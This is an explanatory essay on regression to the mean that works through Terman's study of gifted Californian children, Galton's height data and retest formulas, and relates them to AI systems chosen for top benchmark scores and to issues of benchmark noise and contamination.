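# Terman's gifted children and regression to the mean in AI systems chosen for top scores

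## High scores, luck and second tests

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people chosen for extreme scores to score, on average, closer to their group's mean when they take a comparable test again. This can happen without any decline in ability, because a very high score usually reflects some good luck as well as ability, and the luck does not carry over to the next test. In the 1920s, the American psychologist Lewis Terman picked about 1,500 Californian children, most of them for scoring 140 or more on an intelligence test, and later retests of some of them gave a lower average. The same effect can appear when companies and researchers pick the artificial intelligence (AI) system with the highest score on a standard set of tasks and then test it again.

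### IQ scores and benchmark scores

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, compares a person's test result with those of other people of about the same age. In Terman's day it was a literal quotient. The tester worked out a child's "mental age", divided it by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who did as well as the average ten-year-old scored 125. Modern test makers instead try the test on a large sample, set the average score to 100 and scale the results so that the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points (some older scales used 16). On a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, here between 85 and 115.

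If IQ scores follow the bell curve exactly, about 4 people in 1,000 score 140 or above with a standard deviation of 15, and about 6 in 1,000 with a standard deviation of 16. But among the people used to set the norms for the 1937 revision of Terman's test, about 13 in 1,000 scored 140 or above. By any of these figures, far more people are a little below 140 than above it, so a test that errs by a few points has many more chances to put someone wrongly above 140 than wrongly below it.

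Evaluators usually test AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks such as exam questions, programming jobs or logic puzzles. The score is usually the percentage solved. A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems by their benchmark scores; Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, mention those hosted by the companies Vellum and Hugging Face. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes the development of language models, the AI systems that produce text, as increasingly organized around scores and rankings. It says this approach assumes that a high score reliably indicates greater ability on new problems.

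### What a score is made of

The theory that psychologists use for this question is about a century old. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, introduce it by imagining one pupil who takes the same mathematics test 100 times without learning, tiring or remembering anything. The scores still vary because the pupil sometimes guesses, misreads a question or feels more alert. In their example the scores average 19.3, and that average is the pupil's true score. Each observed score X is the true score T plus a measurement error E, which may be positive or negative, so X = T + E.

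A person's true score here means their average over repeated sittings, which can differ from what they know. Traub and Rowley give the case of a person with such good test-taking technique that every result overstates their knowledge. That person has a high true score, because the overstatement is a bias that recurs at every sitting, and measurement error covers only the scatter around the average.

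Testers can't give a pupil the same test 100 times, so they give many people two comparable tests. Traub and Rowley show the results of 199 eighth-grade pupils who took two 30-question mathematics tests built to be equally hard. Most pupils got similar scores on both, but a few did not. One went from 27 to 16 and another from 5 to 16.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's scores that reflects true differences between its members. Suppose the variance of the scores (the standard deviation squared) is 100. Traub and Rowley point out that true differences could account for 90 and error for 10, or true differences for 40 and error for 60. The reliability is 0.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. One round of testing cannot distinguish the two cases, but two rounds can, because under the standard assumptions the correlation between people's scores on two comparable tests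 equals the reliability.

The investigator decides what counts as "comparable", and the decision changes the answer. According to Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, two versions of a test taken on the same day usually agree better than two taken days apart, because the longer gap adds differences between occasions. Over a lifetime, scores can also differ because of real change. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, intelligence test scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80, which is high for a gap of seven decades but well short of 1.

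Lee and Harris also state the condition that everything else here depends on. Errors average out to zero across a whole population and in any subgroup, unless someone chose the subgroup by looking at the observed scores. Good and bad luck will cancel among left-handed pupils, but not among the pupils with the highest marks, because good luck helped put them in that group.

### Tossing coins twice

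Regression to the mean is complete in a game of pure chance. If 1,000 people each toss ten fair coins, they will average about 5 heads. Chance alone should give about 55 of them eight or more heads, and this group will average about 8.2. If those 55 toss again, their average will fall to about 5, because every player's true score is 5 and the game's reliability is zero.

The result changes if the players really differ. If 500 players have coins that land heads 60 percent of the time and the other 500 have coins that land heads 40 percent of the time, their true scores are 6 and 4, and the overall average is still 5. About 90 players will get eight heads or more, about 84 of them with the good coins and 6 with the bad ones. Together they average 8.3. In the second round, those with good coins average 6 and those with bad coins average 4, so the group averages 5.9. It loses most of its lead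 over the other players but keeps some of it.

Nearly all of the drop comes from players who really were better than average and also had a lucky round. The six players with bad coins, who got into the top group by a fluke, account for very little of it. Without them, the group would still fall from 8.3 to 6.

In this game, about 29 percent of the variation in scores comes from the coins' true differences, and the chosen players kept about 26 percent of their lead. The two figures are close because the share of a lead that players keep should, on average, match the share of variation that comes from true differences. We can use this relationship to estimate how far Terman's children should have fallen by chance alone.

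The players with the fewest heads tend to improve on a second try, but only by chance. In the fair-coin game, about 55 people get two heads or fewer, and they average about 5 the next time. The mathematics pupils show the same pattern, although their scores also reflect real ability. Traub and Rowley print the scores of 24 of them, twelve from the top on the first test and twelve from the bottom. The top twelve's average fell from 24.9 on the first test to 23.3 on the second, while the bottom twelve's rose from 6.3 to 9.3.

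These averages predict individual results poorly. Of the top twelve pupils, five scored lower, four got the same score again and three did better, so predicting a lower score for each would have been wrong for seven of them. Two pupils, who dropped 11 and 9 points, account for the group's entire fall; the other ten gained one point between them.

### Galton's families

The term "regression" comes from the English scientist Francis Galton, who found the effect in seeds and then in people. In his 1886 paper, *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, he recalls that the offspring of large seeds were smaller than their parents and the offspring of very small seeds were larger. He wanted human evidence, so he offered prizes for family records and collected the heights of 930 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's,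 then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The children of tall couples were taller than average, but less so than their parents. On average, a child's height was only two thirds as far from the general mean of 68¼ inches as the mid-parent height was.

Regression to the mean appears whenever two measurements correlate imperfectly and someone selects on one of them, whichever came first in time. Galton thought it was a law of heredity. He argued that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from remoter ancestors, who taken together are average, and he compared the result to pouring a fixed proportion of water into wine. But Bland and Altman (1994), in *Statistic Notes*, use his data to show that the pattern also runs backward. Parents with a mid-height between 70 and 71 inches had children who averaged 69.5 inches, against a general mean of 68.2, while children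 between 70 and 71 inches had parents who averaged only 69.0. Children can't dilute their parents' heights, so ancestry can't explain the pattern, and Bland and Altman call it a statistical phenomenon, not a genetic one. Galton had noticed the backward relation himself, and estimated that the parents deviated from the mean by one third as much as their children.

Regression to the mean results from selection. Nothing pushes the selected people toward the average, and the population does not bunch up around its mean over time. If all 1,000 coin-tossers had played the second round, about 55 would have reached eight heads, as in the first round, but nearly all of them would have been different people.

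Still, people often read a cause into regression to the mean. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, warn that when doctors choose patients for an extreme measurement, treat them and measure again, they can easily credit the treatment with a change that chance produced. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman encountered a similar mistake while telling flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. An experienced instructor objected that cadets he praised usually did worse on the next attempt, while cadets he screamed at usually did better. His observation was correct, but he praised cadets after unusually good flights and screamed at them after unusually bad ones, so most of them would have changed in the same way even if he had said nothing.

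### From children to AI systems

Most benchmark reports already treat an AI system much as Traub and Rowley treat their pupil, whether or not the evaluators intend it. Jo and Wilson argue that averaging correct answers over a set of questions assumes X = T + E, with errors that are random and unrelated to ability. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the much larger universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is the AI counterpart of a true score. A system whose generalized accuracy is 70 percent will typically score about 3 percentage points above or below that figure on a 200-question benchmark, purely because of which questions the benchmark happens to include. NIST's analysis of 22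 language models found pairs that differed clearly on the benchmark's own questions, but the evidence for a difference on the wider universe was too weak to establish one.

Luck can also enter when a system answers the same question twice. NIST compared two groups of tasks on which a set of models scored about 83 percent. One group asked about small tables of data, the other whether a logical argument was valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table questions varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. Rerunning the table questions would therefore reproduce much of the luck in the original score, and removing that luck takes new questions. A second test of an AI system can be a rerun or a fresh set of tasks, and the two should produce different amounts of regression to the mean.

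Jo and Wilson doubt that the model used for human test scores fully applies to AI systems. Rewording, formatting, surrounding text and the settings under which a system runs push its scores in a consistent direction instead of scattering them. A system that happens to suit a benchmark's phrasing will do well on it every time, like Traub and Rowley's expert test-taker, but do worse on questions worded differently. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a system's training material, has a similar effect. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* extends the concern to training material that merely points toward the right answers. To try to prevent contamination, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that scores models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

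So a drop on the second test could have several causes, including chance. Terman's children were not shown millions of questions in advance or built to do well on his test, as an AI system may be. But like the system at the top of a leaderboard, they were noticed because of a high score. Does an AI system picked for a top score behave like a child picked for a high IQ?

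## How Terman chose the children and what later tests showed

From about 1850, doctors and educators had warned that clever children were neurotic and would become stupid or insane after adolescence. Their slogan was "early ripe, early rot". Terman and Oden (1947), in *The Gifted Child Grows Up*, recall that Terman reviewed the literature in 1904 and found this opinion so nearly unanimous that he accepted it. His own work with bright children later changed his mind. In 1921 the Commonwealth Fund of New York gave him the money to find a thousand or more of California's highest-scoring children and follow them into adult life, which let him test the belief. Anyone who still believed in early rot would have expected the children's scores to fall, and would have taken even a fall caused entirely by the way Terman chose them as proof.

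### From the classroom to the full test

Terman chose most of the children using the Stanford-Binet, his 1916 revision of a French test by Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon. An examiner gives it to one child at a time. Terman couldn't afford to test every pupil in the state this way, so he searched mainly in large and medium-sized towns and used cheaper screening to decide who would take it.

Terman first asked teachers to nominate children. In grades three to eight, each teacher ranked the three brightest pupils in the class and also named the youngest pupil and the brightest from the year before. The nominated children in each school then took a group intelligence test together. Those with promising scores took a shortened Stanford-Binet, and those who passed a set score on that took the full version. No group test worked well enough for grades one and two, so the assistants gave the children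 nominated there the Binet without a group test first. They did the fieldwork between September 1921 and July 1922, after two months of preparation in which Terman's team checked that everyone gave the test in the same way.

The question about the youngest child in the class turned out to be the most useful, because that child qualified slightly more often than the one the teacher thought brightest. Terman and Oden attribute this to teachers judging pupils by how much they know and making little allowance for age. Terman's IQ scores did allow for age, so a young child who kept up with older classmates would score high.

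This search produced the main group of 661 children, 354 boys and 307 girls, from about 160,000 pupils. Terman (1925) had given the count as 643 in *Mental and Physical Traits of a Thousand Gifted Children*, and he later added some siblings who had been too young to test at first.

Other children came in by less systematic routes. A second group of 365 qualified on the Stanford-Binet. Terman already knew about a third of them from earlier testing, and volunteers in smaller towns found most of the others. A third group of 444 qualified on group tests, and nearly all were high-school pupils who took the Terman Group Test. Another 58 brothers and sisters qualified in 1927-28, which brought the study to 1,528 people.

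### The line at 140

Terman used a form of cutoff selection, which means taking everyone who scores above a fixed line. For the Stanford-Binet the line was an IQ of 140, which Terman and Oden call "purely arbitrary". They wanted a group within the top 1 percent of pupils, and they did not think that everyone above 140 was a potential genius. For the group tests, a child had to score in the top 1 percent of the pupils used to set the test's norms.

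Terman also admitted some children who scored below the cutoff of 140. Terman and Oden mention 62 with IQs from 135 to 139 in their text, but their tables list 65 on the Stanford-Binet and another 108 on the Terman Group Test. Most of those below 140 were either siblings of children already in the study or older pupils whose scores Terman thought were too low because the test did not have enough hard questions. A test's ceiling, the highest score it can register, hides differences among the ablest children. Terman raised the older children's scores to allow for this, but he and Oden thought many of the increases were too small.

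The 1,070 children who qualified on the Stanford-Binet had an average IQ of 151.0. Their scores ran from 135 to 200, but more than half were below 150 and only 77 were at 170 or above. The 428 who qualified on the Terman Group Test averaged 142.6, and none reached 170. Terman and Oden attribute the lower scores to the group test's lower ceiling, which they think reduced the average by at least 8 or 10 points. They conclude that the whole study group averaged about 151 on the Stanford-Binet scale, a little over three standard deviations above the average child.

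These averages come from the same tests used to select the children. A child who would usually score 137 but got 143 on the day counts toward the average of 151, while one who would usually score 143 but got 137 was, with few exceptions, left out.

### How many children he missed

To check the method, Terman's team tested every pupil in three schools after the teachers had made their nominations. Terman and Oden report that the usual search would have found close to 90 percent of the children who could have qualified. In 1925, Terman had written more cautiously that he had found at least 80 percent and possibly 90.

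In *Possible Sampling Bias in Genetic Studies of Genius*, Keating (1975) argued that the search missed many more qualifying children. Terman's 1925 book counts 168,000 pupils as searched. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16, about 1,042 of them should have reached an IQ of 140, but Terman found 649. Keating also tried the percentages Terman published for the 1916 test, which predict about 840 children, against 639 found. Keating concluded that the search had missed between about a quarter and 40 percent of the qualifying children, probably mostly those with IQs between 140 and 150.

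Neither estimate is very firm. At Keating's rate, three schools of 500 pupils each would have had only about nine children above 140 in total, so Terman's check may have rested on a few cases. Keating's method depends on the bell curve, which fits Terman's highest scores badly. With a standard deviation of 16, the curve predicts one or two children at 170 or above in a school population of 250,000, roughly the number from which Terman drew the whole study. He found 77, a surplus that could not have come from missing some children near the 140 cutoff.

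Terman guessed that the children he missed were a little less advanced in school, and that some were very shy, lazy or slow to adapt. Most of the children he found had impressed a teacher and done well on shorter tests before they took the full one, so luck affected their selection somewhat less than it would have with a single test.

### The retest of 1927-28

Terman's assistants returned six years later and spent a year retesting the children and interviewing their parents and teachers. They gave the Stanford-Binet to children under thirteen and the Terman Group Test to the rest. By then the main group averaged about sixteen, so only 73 children took the Stanford-Binet again. Their scores had fallen by an average of about 8 points, with the 38 boys losing 3 on average and the 35 girls 13.

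The 73 children retested in 1927-28 are the most direct evidence of a fall, because they took the same test twice. But they were only about 7 percent of the 1,070 who had qualified on the Stanford-Binet, and they were unusually young. They were under thirteen at the retest, so they had been about seven at most when Terman first tested the group, and Terman and Oden point out that young children's scores vary more than those of older ones. When many of the group took another test as adults, those who had qualified on the Stanford-Binet before the age of seven averaged 78 points, compared with 93 for those who had qualified between seven and ten and 99 for those between eleven and thirteen. Because the 73 children came from the part of the group that later scored lowest, their fall is probably larger than a retest of all 1,070 would have found.

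On the Terman Group Test, the older children scored more points than they had the first time, but their estimated IQs fell slightly because they had improved by a little less than they needed to keep the same lead over others their age. The test's ceiling may also have limited some scores. Terman and Oden warn that the tests of 1927-28 had too few hard questions to give IQs strictly comparable with the first ones.

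The assistants then gave extra tests to the children whose scores had changed most. The Stanford-Binet IQs of 27 of the 73 children had risen or fallen by 15 points or more, and these children took another individual test, the Herring-Binet. Another 26, whose IQs on the group test had dropped markedly, took a second version of it. In most cases the new result agreed with the retest. The children whose IQs had dropped also did worse than the rest of the group on tests of school subjects. Terman and Oden concluded that some of the losses were real, that there were fewer real gains than real losses, and that a few children had almost certainly dropped 20 points or more.

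The extra tests make it unlikely that the second score was low just because a child had a bad day. The first score could still have been high by luck, since that would also produce one high result followed by two lower ones that agree with each other.

Terman and Oden wrote that any group picked for a very high or very low IQ will ordinarily move toward the general average on a later test, "even the following week". A child's mind changes little in a week, so a shift that soon would come from the scores themselves. After allowing for this, they judged that the group as a whole had "pretty well maintained" its standing, with most members still in the top 1 or 2 percent.

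Another retest from the same year shows that the way a group was chosen matters. Some of the children had taken a test of their interests in 1922-23, and 91 of them took it again in 1927-28. Their individual scores changed a great deal, with a correlation between the two tests of 0.50 for social interests, 0.38 for intellectual interests and only 0.15 for interest in activities. Yet the spread of scores across the group was almost the same both times. Terman had not picked the children for their answers to this test, so good and bad luck could cancel out, which was not possible on the intelligence test.

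### The adult test of 1940

By 1940 the group's average age was about 30, and Terman needed a test hard enough for them and short enough for busy people. He couldn't find one, so he and his colleagues wrote the Concept Mastery test, which takes about half an hour. The first part has 120 pairs of words, such as "diatribe" and "invective", and the person marks each pair as having the same or opposite meanings. The second part has 70 analogies. In one, the person has to work out what goes with Einstein as evolution goes with Darwin. People lose marks for wrong answers, and a perfect score is 190.

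Of the 1,467 members then alive, 954 (about 65 percent) took the test. They averaged 96 points, and the highest score was 172, so the ceiling was no longer a problem. A class of 96 Stanford seniors averaged 63, and 527 husbands and wives of group members averaged 61. But 65 members (about 7 percent) scored below 50, which Terman and Oden thought was close to the average for American college students. They suspected that some of these people had not tried hard, since a few had graduated with honours or done very well in law, medicine or engineering.

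The children who had scored highest on the Stanford-Binet also had the highest averages as adults:

| Childhood IQ | Men tested | Men's average on the 1940 test | Women tested | Women's average on the 1940 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135-139 | 22 | 84.5 | 15 | 68.5 |
| 140-149 | 167 | 89.2 | 173 | 87.8 |
| 150-159 | 108 | 101.1 | 79 | 93.7 |
| 160-169 | 37 | 105.3 | 29 | 104.2 |
| 170 and above | 22 | 118.1 | 17 | 115.1 |

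The standard deviation within most rows was about 30 points, nearly as much as the gap between the top and bottom rows' averages for men. As a result, many people with childhood IQs in the 140s later outscored people whose childhood IQs were above 160.

### What the adult scores meant in IQ points

The 1940 scores don't directly show whether the group had declined relative to other adults. Nobody had given the Concept Mastery test to a cross-section of American adults, so the general average and spread were unknown, and 96 points couldn't be converted to an IQ. Quinn McNemar, a Stanford colleague who advised Terman on statistics, tried to estimate the average and spread in a chapter of the 1947 book.

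McNemar estimated the general population's standard deviation on the Concept Mastery test from groups who had also taken a test whose average and spread in the general population were known. One group was 81 students at Wilson College, whose Stanford-Binet IQs had a standard deviation of 9.6, against 16.5 in the general population. He assumed that the spread of their Concept Mastery scores was narrower in the same proportion. Their standard deviation on that test was 22, so the general population's would be about 38. Estimates from the other groups differed, and the weighted average was 45.

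Next he estimated the average for all adults. These groups scored about 1.25 standard deviations above the general population on the tests with known norms, and they averaged 58.4 on the Concept Mastery test. Subtracting 1.25 times 45 from 58.4 gave about 2 points.

McNemar used the scores of the 632 members of Terman's group who had taken the Stanford-Binet as children and the new test as adults. They averaged 95 on the new test, 93 points above his estimate for the general population. Taking 45 points as the standard deviation, that is about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 134. Their childhood average was 152, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. By this estimate, they had kept about two thirds of their lead. If IQ followed the bell curve exactly, about one person in 1,500 would reach the group's childhood average, and about one in 55 would reach its adult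 average.

McNemar's result was, as he said, "a crude approximation". The test had too few easy questions to tell apart the lower half of the adult population, so he estimated the average adult's score by extending a line drawn through the scores of people who did far better. Other calculations from the same kind of data put the group between 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. When they applied to Stanford at about sixteen or seventeen, 170 members had also taken a college aptitude test by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, and as a group they scored 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.

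Terman preferred a smaller estimate of the loss. He thought the published norms for several of McNemar's tests were unreliable, because he knew from experience how hard it was to find a random sample of adults. Using only the Wilson College students, he put the general population's standard deviation at 37 instead of 45, which placed the group 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at an IQ of about 140. By this estimate, the group had kept nearly four fifths of its lead. The two estimates differ by about 6 IQ points, mostly because they use different values for the uncertain standard deviation. Terman hoped to settle the difference by giving a random sample of the group the newer Stanford-Binet of 1937. Under either estimate, he attributed much of the apparent loss to measurement error and differences between the two tests.

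The large difference between boys and girls in 1927-28 had almost disappeared by this time. Men averaged 98 on the adult test and women 94, a difference of less than 2 IQ points by either McNemar's conversion or Terman's. The 13-point fall among 35 young girls is therefore a poor guide to what happened to the women in the study.

A memoir of Terman published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes "a certain small regression of the top group toward mediocrity", and adds that the study still strengthened his belief that each person has a basic, unchanging intelligence. "Small" is fair in that the children, as a group, plainly did not become ordinary adults, but it is less fair given that they had lost between a fifth and a third of their lead.

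In 1955 Melita Oden and Nancy Bayley, a psychologist who had tested group members around San Francisco Bay for the 1940 study, published an analysis of how the group's scores had changed during adulthood. According to *What Is Intelligence?*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, Bayley knew that earlier studies had consistently found most mental abilities declining after about 21. She found that the scores of Terman's group had risen. This doesn't contradict the group's earlier fall, because other adults may have improved too. Terman had also chosen the group for their childhood scores, not for anything they did in 1940, so there was no reason to expect chance to lower their average again.

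## How much of the fall chance explains

If Terman had retested his children within a month, their average should have fallen by about 5 points, from 151 to 146, without any child becoming less able. A formula calculates this expected fall from the correlation between the two tests.

### The retest formula

Let M be the average of the population the children came from, S the chosen group's average on the first test, and r the correlation between the first and second tests in that whole population. Then:

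expected retest average = M + r × (S − M)

S − M is the group's lead over everyone else, and r is the share of that lead the group should keep.

Because an observed score is a true score plus a measurement error, a chosen child's lead on the first test is partly a true lead and partly luck. On average, the true share of the lead equals the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. This ratio is the test's reliability, and r, the correlation between the two tests, estimates it if the tests are comparable. The children keep their true lead on the second test, but their new measurement errors are unrelated to the old ones, so they average zero even in a group that had good luck the first time.

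The formula uses the same true share of a lead for high and very high scores, which is right if true scores and errors both follow the bell curve. But Terman found far more children at 170 or above than the curve predicts. The highest scorers should fall by less than the formula gives if those extra high scores reflect real ability, and by more if they come from unusually large errors.

The correlation also has to come from the whole population. Children who all score above 140 differ little from one another, so errors make up a larger share of the differences among them, and their childhood and adult scores correlate weakly. Within Terman's group, McNemar found a correlation of only 0.30 between childhood IQ and the 1940 test. With 0.30, the formula gives an average adult IQ of about 115, far below McNemar's estimate of 134 and Terman's of 140.

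Finally, the two tests need the same average and spread, and practice on one must not improve scores on the other. If the averages or spreads differ, the part of the lead that remains has to be converted into the second test's units and added to that test's average.

The value of r depends on the time between the tests. Thorndike (1940), in *"Constancy" of the IQ*, describes a curve he had fitted to earlier studies of schoolchildren. (This is Robert Thorndike, whose father Edward wrote the college aptitude test that some of Terman's group took.) His curve put the correlation at about 0.90 for an immediate retest and 0.70 after five years. For a group that averaged 151 in a population averaging 100, the formula gives:

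| Correlation (r) | Expected retest average | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 146 | 5 |
| 0.85 | 143 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 141 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 136 | 15 |

On an immediate retest no child has had time to change, so the 5-point fall comes from measurement error alone. McNemar also estimated that measurement error accounts for 4 or 5 points. After five years, real changes in children's standing among others of their age add to the fall. A child who scores at the top at age six has probably developed faster than usual until then, and there is no reason to expect that pace to continue. These changes therefore lower a top group's average much as luck does, even when the population as a whole stays the same.

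### The fall of 1927-28

The 73 children who took the Stanford-Binet again scored about 7.8 points lower on average. If they started near 151, they kept about 85 percent of their lead over the average of 100, which means an r of about 0.85. The starting point is an assumption, because 151 is the average of all 1,070 children who qualified on the Stanford-Binet and these 73 were among the youngest. But the choice makes little difference, since starting averages of 145 and 157 would give an r of 0.83 and 0.86.

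Measurement error explains 4 or 5 points of this fall, which is between half and two thirds of it. The remaining 3 points or so are uncertain because the group was small. Since 27 of the 73 children changed by 15 points or more, the individual changes must have had a standard deviation of about 15, which gives the average fall a margin of error of 3 or 4 points either way. The fall expected from measurement error alone is at the edge of that margin.

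Thorndike's correlation of 0.70 implies a fall of 15 points over five years, about twice what Terman's assistants found over six. Part of the difference may arise because the published correlations are too low, since some of the groups studied probably had a narrower range of ability than the general population. The spread of IQs may also widen as children grow, which would raise high scores and offset some of the fall. Thorndike found support for this in two studies. Lincoln grouped children by their first score and found that the top groups declined, while Cattell grouped children by the average of their first and last scores and found that the top groups rose. Luck on the two tests counts equally in the average, so it should not make a group rise or fall, and Thorndike attributed the rise to a widening spread.

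Thorndike also describes a gifted group that kept its standing well. Hollingworth and Kaunitz followed 116 children who had scored 135 or more at about the age of eight, and gave them the Army Alpha, an adult group test, ten years later. On that test, 82 percent were in the top 1 percent and none was close to average. However, the top 1 percent was defined by the Army's norms, which may have been easier to reach than norms for eighteen-year-olds in general.

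### Test ceilings and different tests

A low ceiling on the second test would lower scores even without luck or a change in ability. At six, a child needed to do as well as an average nine-year-old to get an IQ of 150. At twelve, the same IQ required a mental age of 18, and the Stanford-Binet had few questions that hard. The ceiling probably lowered some children's scores in 1927-28, but it didn't stop all of them from improving. Terman and Oden mention a boy who scored 140 at five and 162 at eleven. A ceiling should also have affected boys as well as girls, and the boys lost only 3 points for all reasons combined. Unless something else raised the boys' scores, the ceiling can't have had much effect.

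The second test may also have measured different abilities. Even the Stanford-Binet may not measure quite the same abilities at six and twelve, because it sets different tasks at different ages. Terman and Oden doubted that any second test could match the first closely enough to keep the expected fall below about 8 points, which is almost exactly the fall that the assistants found. McNemar, who also allowed for real changes from growth, schooling and home life, thought "one need not look further for an explanation of the drop". His reasoning is plausible, but the 8-point figure was a judgment, and nobody had measured how far the Stanford-Binet's content shifted between those ages.

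Test differences matter more for the adult scores, because the 1940 test was new and had a different format. McNemar estimated that the group had lost 17 or 18 points. Terman and Oden attributed about half of this to measurement error and differences between the tests, and the other 9 or 10 points to growth, education and environment. Terman's smaller estimate, from the Wilson College students, left only 3 or 4 points for real change, which Terman and Oden thought was too low. They settled on a real loss of 5 to 10 points.

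McNemar also worked the formula backward. If the group had kept about 66 percent of its lead, the correlation between childhood IQ and the adult test in the general population would be 0.66. He considered that reasonable, but he had derived the correlation from the fall, so it couldn't also confirm that the fall was normal. *Developmental Changes in High Cognitive Ability Children* (Blanch, Escorial and Colom, 2025) cites an independent estimate from a pooled analysis of fifteen twin and adoption studies, in which the stability of scores was about 0.6 at age ten. Terman's Stanford-Binet children were 9.7 years old on average when first tested. With a correlation of 0.6, their expected adult average would be about 131, slightly lower than McNemar's estimate. The adult fall is therefore about what ordinary changes in children's relative scores as they grow would produce, and it doesn't support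 "early ripe, early rot".

### Did some children really decline?

Terman's assistants gave extra tests to children whose scores had changed greatly, which helps separate luck from real change. Suppose a child scores 155 and then 135 without any change in ability. If both tests have a reliability of 0.90, the two scores are equally good evidence, and the best estimate of the child's true score is about 143, slightly below their midpoint. A third score should therefore average about 143, which is 8 points higher than the second. If the child's ability has really declined, the third score should stay near 135.

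In most cases the third result agreed with the second, which suggests real change. But Terman and Oden describe this agreement only in general terms, and a child who dropped 20 points and then regained 8 might still have seemed to confirm the drop.

The number of large changes is weaker evidence. With an r of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 16, about 15 of the 73 children should have changed by 15 points or more, and the assistants found 27. But Terman's way of calculating IQ magnified errors in high scores, as McNemar pointed out in work that Thorndike cites. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 150 performs like an average fifteen-year-old. If the test misjudges both by one year of mental age, the ten-year-old's IQ changes by 10 points and the fifteen-year-old's by fewer than 7. If scores near 150 vary 1.5 times as much as scores near 100, about 24 of the 73 should have changed by 15 points or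 more, close to the 27 found.

The children whose IQs dropped also did worse than the others in school subjects, but luck could explain this too. A child with a true score of 140 who once got a lucky 155 will probably do worse at school than a child whose true score is 155.

Better evidence comes from comparing gifted pupils in 1928 with gifted pupils of similar age in 1922. The 1928 pupils had lower educational quotients, a measure of school attainment for age, by 6 points for boys and 10 for girls. Luck on the Stanford-Binet should have affected both groups in much the same way. The main difference is that the 1922 pupils had just qualified, while the 1928 pupils had qualified about six years earlier. The gap suggests that some of the 1928 pupils had really lost ground, but it doesn't prove it, because teachers had nominated the 1922 pupils partly for their schoolwork at the time, and the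 1928 pupils had qualified at a younger age, when scores are less stable.

### The gap between boys and girls

No single value of r can account for a loss of 3 points among boys and 13 among girls, because boys and girls in the full Stanford-Binet group had nearly the same average, 151.5 and 150.4. With an r of 0.85, a group would need a starting average of about 187 to lose 13 points and about 120 to lose 3. Explaining both losses would take an r of about 0.94 for boys and 0.74 for girls.

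The gap is also unlikely to be due to a small sample. Given how much individual changes varied, a 10-point difference between groups of this size is about three times its standard error and would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. The girls' larger shortfall in school attainment also suggests that the gap was not due to chance. Something probably lowered these girls' scores relative to the boys', but the effect may have been temporary or specific to the 35 who took the test, because men and women in the group scored almost equally in 1940.

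### Which average the children fell toward

The calculation so far has used 100, the general average, for M. But the children came from a pool that teachers had already picked as bright, so its average must have been higher. If it was 120, an r of 0.90 would give a retest average of 148, a fall of only 3 points.

That calculation changes the average but not the correlation. Nominated children are more alike than children in general, so errors of the same size account for a larger share of the differences between their scores. If their scores had a standard deviation of 12 instead of 16, the reliability within the pool would be about 0.82, and the expected retest average would be between 145 and 146, almost the same as the figure calculated from the general average.

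The two methods agree so closely partly because of the numbers chosen and partly because, by Terman's estimate, his search found 80 to 90 percent of the children who could have qualified. These were nearly the same children he would have chosen by testing everyone, and for that group the general average is the right one to use. If Keating was right that the search missed up to 40 percent, being nominated was additional evidence of ability, and the children found should have fallen slightly less than the formula gives.

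### A second retest and the missing control group

Measurement error should lower a chosen group's average only once. Luck on the first test helped decide who got in, but luck on the second and third tests did not, so it averages out both times. If ability is unchanged, the group should average about 146 on both retests. A further fall would need another cause, such as real change or a different kind of test.

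In a study that Thorndike reviews, R. R. Brown followed 58 people who took a first retest within two years of the original test and a second at least five years after it. The original test correlated at 0.86 with the first retest but only 0.61 with the second. In a group chosen for original scores averaging 151, those correlations would mean an average of about 144 on the first retest and about 131 on the second. Measurement error can't explain the extra 13-point fall, assuming that the two retests were equally reliable. Terman's group also seemed to fall further between 1928 and 1940, but most of them took a different kind of test in 1940.

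Terman needed a control group of ordinary children who took the Stanford-Binet in both 1921-22 and 1927-28. Their scores would have given him the correlation over that interval and shown whether the average child's score had changed too. He had no retests of ordinary children, though he did have control groups for other purposes. These included 533 children who took his character tests, and in 1928 he compared new teacher ratings of the gifted group with ratings of ordinary pupils from 1921-22. Retesting some of the gifted children soon after their first test would also have measured the effect of error directly, which McNemar could only estimate.

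Terman and Oden had no random sample of the general population to compare the adults with. They suspected that even Gallup's opinion polls rarely reached the lowest-scoring tenth.

### Hunter College Elementary School

Hunter College Elementary School in New York has tested and chosen children at about five, much younger than Terman's were. *Genius Revisited*, a 1993 book by Rena Subotnik and colleagues, reports on a follow-up of pupils from 1948 to 1960, whose average IQ had been 157. Of about 600 former pupils, 210 answered a questionnaire. More than 80 percent had at least a master's degree, but none had transformed a field, and the researchers wondered whether the school had failed to push them.

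The online essayist Gwern argues in *Genius Revisited Revisited* that this result needs no such explanation. IQ at age five has a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with adult IQ. Using 0.5 and an average of 110, Gwern calculates an expected adult average of 110 + 0.5 × (157 − 110), or about 133. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 70 reaches 133, while only about one in 14,000 reaches 157. The book doesn't report these pupils' adult IQs, so the prediction of 133 can't be checked against them.

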